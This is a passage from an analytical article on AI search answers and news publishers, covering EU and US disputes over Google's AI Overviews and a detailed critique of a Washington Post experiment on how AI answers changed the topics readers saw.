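The European Commission opened an investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews without giving them a way to refuse. The Commission also sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out setting. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that answers were due on 28 August 2026. The setting opened outside the UK three days later, so most publishers had to judge it without having tried it.

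The dispute has spread to France, where overviews launched on 22 July. In August a press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for using articles in its answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In October five publisher groups gave the Commission evidence from the French launch, and its investigation could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of Google's global revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Payment would help fund reporting but wouldn't by itself bring more readers to the articles.

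In a separate case about Google Search, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google ranks its own services, such as flight and hotel search, more favourably than allowed by the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms. That decision doesn't settle the case about AI Overviews.

In the United States, the publisher Penske Media and the study-help company Chegg sued Google over the lack of a free choice about the use of their content in AI Overviews. A district court dismissed both cases in 2026, and both companies have appealed. Liu found that the overviews cited the two companies' sites as often after the opt-out became available as before.

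## The Washington Post's experiment with AI answers

The experiments on Google Search counted clicks but did not record which subjects people read about. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published an experiment that recorded this for readers who searched The Washington Post's website. They found that AI answers gave readers a wider range of topics and more topics in common. Both results depend heavily on counting an answer as read as soon as it appears.

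### What readers saw

The study covers 37,561 readers who first searched the site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. The 26,639 control readers saw the usual ranked list of articles. The 10,922 treated readers saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

The newspaper then launched the tool publicly as Ask The Post AI. It drew only on Post articles since 2016 and gave no answer when it found nothing relevant enough, according to launch material reproduced in Price's *Experimental Research Tools* (2024). Langsner, one of the newspaper's product managers, writes in an account titled *The Washington Post* that the tool used Meta's Llama models.

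The Post ran the test and gave the researchers anonymised records. It did not disclose the code that assigned readers to groups or the groups' intended sizes, and the share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day. The researchers therefore compared readers who first searched on the same day. The groups also differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. The Post assigned readers by browser cookie, so a person who used both a phone and a laptop could count as two readers and end up in both groups.

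### Topics and shared information

Lee and colleagues used BERTopic to sort 370,654 articles into 62 topics, then dropped four, including routine weather forecasts and sports broadcast listings. The software could divide an article among several topics, so one that was 60 per cent about politics and 40 per cent about economics added 0.6 to a reader's politics total and 0.4 to their economics total.

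An answer's topic proportions were the average of those of the articles it cited. An answer citing one article entirely about immigration and another split equally between immigration and health care added 0.75 to immigration and 0.25 to health care. Each article opened and each answer displayed therefore counted as one unit of information, whatever its length.

"Shared information" meant information on the 14 of the 58 topics that had reached the most control readers. Israel and Palestine came first, followed by abortion and immigration, but the 14 also included cooking, housing and family advice. Basing the list on control readers kept the AI answers from influencing it. The cut-off at 14 was arbitrary, but lists of 10 and 18 topics gave similar results.

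### How common ground and variety can grow together

| Average per reader | Control | Treated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the 14 shared topics | 0.68 | 1.14 | +69% |
| Information on other topics | 0.69 | 1.34 | +95% |
| All information | 1.36 | 2.48 | +82% |
| Effective number of topics | 4.58 | 5.55 | +21% |
| Share of the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | −4.0 points |

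Readers with AI answers saw more topics and had more in common, the opposite of what the filter-bubble hypothesis predicts. Both could increase because readers saw more in total. For example, one control reader might open an article on immigration and another an article on wildlife, so each sees one topic and they have none in common. With AI answers, the first reader might also see an answer about a hurricane and the second an answer about immigration. Each then sees two topics, and they have immigration in common.

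The amount of information on shared topics grew, but it fell from 50 to 46 per cent of all information. The amount may matter more to someone who worries that citizens no longer know about the same events, and the percentage to someone who worries that a few big stories crowd out everything else.

### More searches, fewer articles per search

Treated readers made 29 per cent more searches and got 41 per cent more information from each. Multiplying the two gives the overall increase:

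1.29 × 1.41 = 1.82, or 82 per cent more information per reader

They read 18 per cent less from articles per search, but the extra searches slightly more than made up for it:

1.29 × 0.82 = 1.06, or 6 per cent more article reading per reader

The records of what readers did next show where the extra searches came from.

| Next action after a search | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
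| Opened an article cited in an answer | 0% | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

The answers did not make people leave sooner. Chapekis and colleagues found that Google sessions ended more often on pages with an overview, but not necessarily because of it. A reader who skips an article and searches again at the Post stays with the newspaper, while one who does so on Google stays with Google, and the publisher may get nothing.

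Lee and colleagues suggest that answers keep people searching and so introduce them to more topics. But people also search again when they haven't found what they wanted. Indignity's *The Washington Post burns its own archive* describes a critic who tried the public version that December. The critic asked for the Post's recent coverage of Pete Hegseth, the nominee for defence secretary, and got five different stories, then four on a second attempt. That is one person's experience with a later version, and the experiment had no measure of satisfaction that could show which explanation is right.

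The difference matters because each new answer adds to a reader's total. A treated reader who rephrased a question three times and never found the right article could get credit for three units of information, while a control reader who did the same would get none.

### Whether a displayed answer counts as reading

Most of the increase in shared information came from the answers. When Lee and colleagues counted only opened articles, 36.9 per cent of control readers and 35.1 per cent of treated readers had seen at least one item mainly about a shared topic. Counting answers as well raised the treated figure to 55.4 per cent. Answers also accounted for 98 per cent of the increase in the amount of shared information.

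The answers should count for something, since people learn from reading them, but they are much shorter than articles. The study's totals imply averages of about 95 words per answer and 1,200 per article, so the total number of words in answers and opened articles rose by only 14 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for units of information.

How much shared information increased therefore depends on how much an answer is worth:

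| Value of one answer | Increase in shared information |
|---|---|
| One article | 69% |
| Half an article | 35% |
| In proportion to its words (about a thirteenth of an article) | 7% |
| Nothing | 1% |

Weighting by words is probably too harsh, because an answer condenses several articles and leaves out much that a reader might skip. Readers also don't finish every article. Both groups spent about 0.15 seconds per word on an article page, or 400 words a minute, which is faster than most people read.

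Many readers seem to have looked at the answers. Treated readers spent about 13 seconds longer on search pages per search. There were roughly three answers for every five searches, so that is about 23 extra seconds per answer, enough to read about 95 words. But nobody recorded which part of the page readers were looking at, so they could have spent some of that time on the links.

In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people in a Melbourne laboratory ten searches on copies of Google's results pages. Participants looked at the AI Overview for an average of 27 seconds and at the ten ordinary results for 15 seconds, even though the ordinary results contained 2.8 times as many words. The participants were mostly young and highly educated, and they were working through set tasks, so they may have read more carefully than someone at home.

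Outside the laboratory, 60 per cent of US adults said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 30 per cent said they did not, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). Those who do read an answer may not finish it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that people pay more attention to the early part of a model's response than to the rest. A reader who stopped after the first sentence would still be credited with the topics of all the cited articles.

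Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the information provided, not how fully people read or understood it. "Shared information consumption" is therefore best understood as shared exposure. The experiment shows that AI answers exposed readers to more of the same topics, but it did not test whether readers learned more of the same things.

### How firm the gain in variety is

The increase in the effective number of topics also depends on counting the answers. For opened articles alone, the number was 4.58 in the control group and 4.61 in the treated group, a difference well within the range of chance.

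The way the researchers assigned topics to answers may have created some of the increase. An answer that cites five articles on five different topics has an effective number of 5, even if its text is almost entirely about one of them, while an article about a single topic has an effective number of 1. Replacing articles with answers can therefore make reading look more varied even if the text people see covers the same subjects as before.

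Lee and colleagues tested this by estimating topics from the text of the answers instead. The gap between the groups grew from 0.97 topics to 4.22. They take this as support because the direction is the same, but such a large jump also suggests the measure is unstable. Software built on full articles may fail to identify the subject of a 95-word text and spread it across many topics.

Another check changed only the topic model's random starting point, which produced 72 topics instead of 58 and reduced the gap to 0.32. This was partly because the two models were able to assign topics to different sets of articles and answers. For the items that both models could assign to topics, the gaps were 0.36 and 0.47. The increase was statistically significant every time, but its size is uncertain.

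The comparison also excludes anyone with fewer than two articles or answers, which removed 70 per cent of control readers but 39 per cent of treated readers. The remaining readers are no longer random samples of the original groups, and the treated group probably includes more casual readers. Comparing exactly two items per reader still gave a gap of 0.96, so the amount people read does not explain the difference. However, this check can't correct for who was left out.

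The shift away from popular topics is more convincing because it also appears in the articles people chose to open. The ten most popular topics' share of those articles fell from 40.7 to 38.1 per cent, and this comparison included about the same proportion of each group. The articles that treated readers opened from an answer's citations were less concentrated on popular topics (33 per cent) than the other articles they opened (40 per cent).

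The reason is unclear. Treated readers did not search for less popular subjects, and the cited articles were on average no less mainstream than the ordinary results for the same query, though the researchers could compare the two sets of articles for only a minority of searches. Readers may have picked the less familiar articles from the citations, perhaps because the answer had already told them enough about the main subject.

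The finding that readers had more in common has a similar problem. The average overlap between two readers more than tripled, from 0.045 to 0.154 units. But a pair scored zero if either reader had no measured information, and answers raised the share of readers with some from about 60 per cent in the control group to about 89 per cent in the treated group. As a result, both readers had some in roughly 37 per cent of control pairs and 80 per cent of treated pairs. Among those pairs alone, topic similarity rose or fell depending on whether the software gave each item several topics or just one.

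### One newspaper and no measure of viewpoints

Every article in the experiment came from the Post, so each reader's effective number of outlets was 1 with or without AI answers. Lee and colleagues point out that a service that draws on many publishers could show people more topics while choosing its sources from only a few outlets.

Existing audits make this a realistic concern. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. About 9 per cent led to news sources, and a few outlets accounted for a large share of those. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for the sites cited across four AI search services, with citations most concentrated in ChatGPT and least in Copilot. Neither figure shows whether ordinary search would have been less concentrated, and in Xu, Iqbal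 and Montgomery's audit of Google it was more concentrated.

The experiment did not measure viewpoint diversity either. The researchers state that overlap in topics does not mean readers saw "the same articles, facts or viewpoints". The archive covers eight years, so one reader could open a 2018 article on Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation and another a 2024 article on a Supreme Court ruling, and both would count as reading about the same topic. As in Ofcom's study, articles that take opposite sides also count as the same topic.

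### An experiment across several publishers

*Publishers Are Losing Their Readers to AI* (2026), from the Post's technology arm, Arc XP, announced a tool that lets other publishers answer questions from their own journalism, which makes the experiment easier to repeat elsewhere. Running it on ten of their sites would show whether the results hold beyond the Post. But each reader would still get answers from one outlet, so a test of outlet diversity needs a single search page that covers all ten archives.

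Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the queries and source articles fixed while varying the answer and its citations separately. Readers could get one of four pages at random:

- a plain list of articles
- the list with five highlighted links above it
- the list with an answer and the same five links
- the list with an answer that must name the outlets that disagree and what each reports

Comparing the second page with the third would isolate the effect of the text, which the Post's experiment could not do. Comparing the third with the fourth would test whether asking for disagreement helps readers learn about it.

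For every search, the researchers would need to record which articles the software found, which it cited and which the reader opened. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the first two for five AI models answering questions about US Senate races. The researchers could then calculate outlet diversity at each stage, grouping reprints of the same agency report. For viewpoint diversity, people could list the conflicting answers in articles on a sample of events, as in DiverseSumm, and check how many of them reached each reader.

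If the researchers gave readers a short quiz the next day, they would not have to decide how much a displayed answer is worth. After the chemical plant explosion, for instance, they could ask how many people were hurt, which most articles report, and whether anyone had warned the company, which only one does. Suppose 10 per cent of readers with ordinary answers knew about the warning, compared with 16 per cent of those whose answers named disagreements. With 500 quiz-takers in each group, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The researchers would have to invite a random sample and pay them to take part, since people who volunteer for a news quiz probably read more of the page than most readers do.
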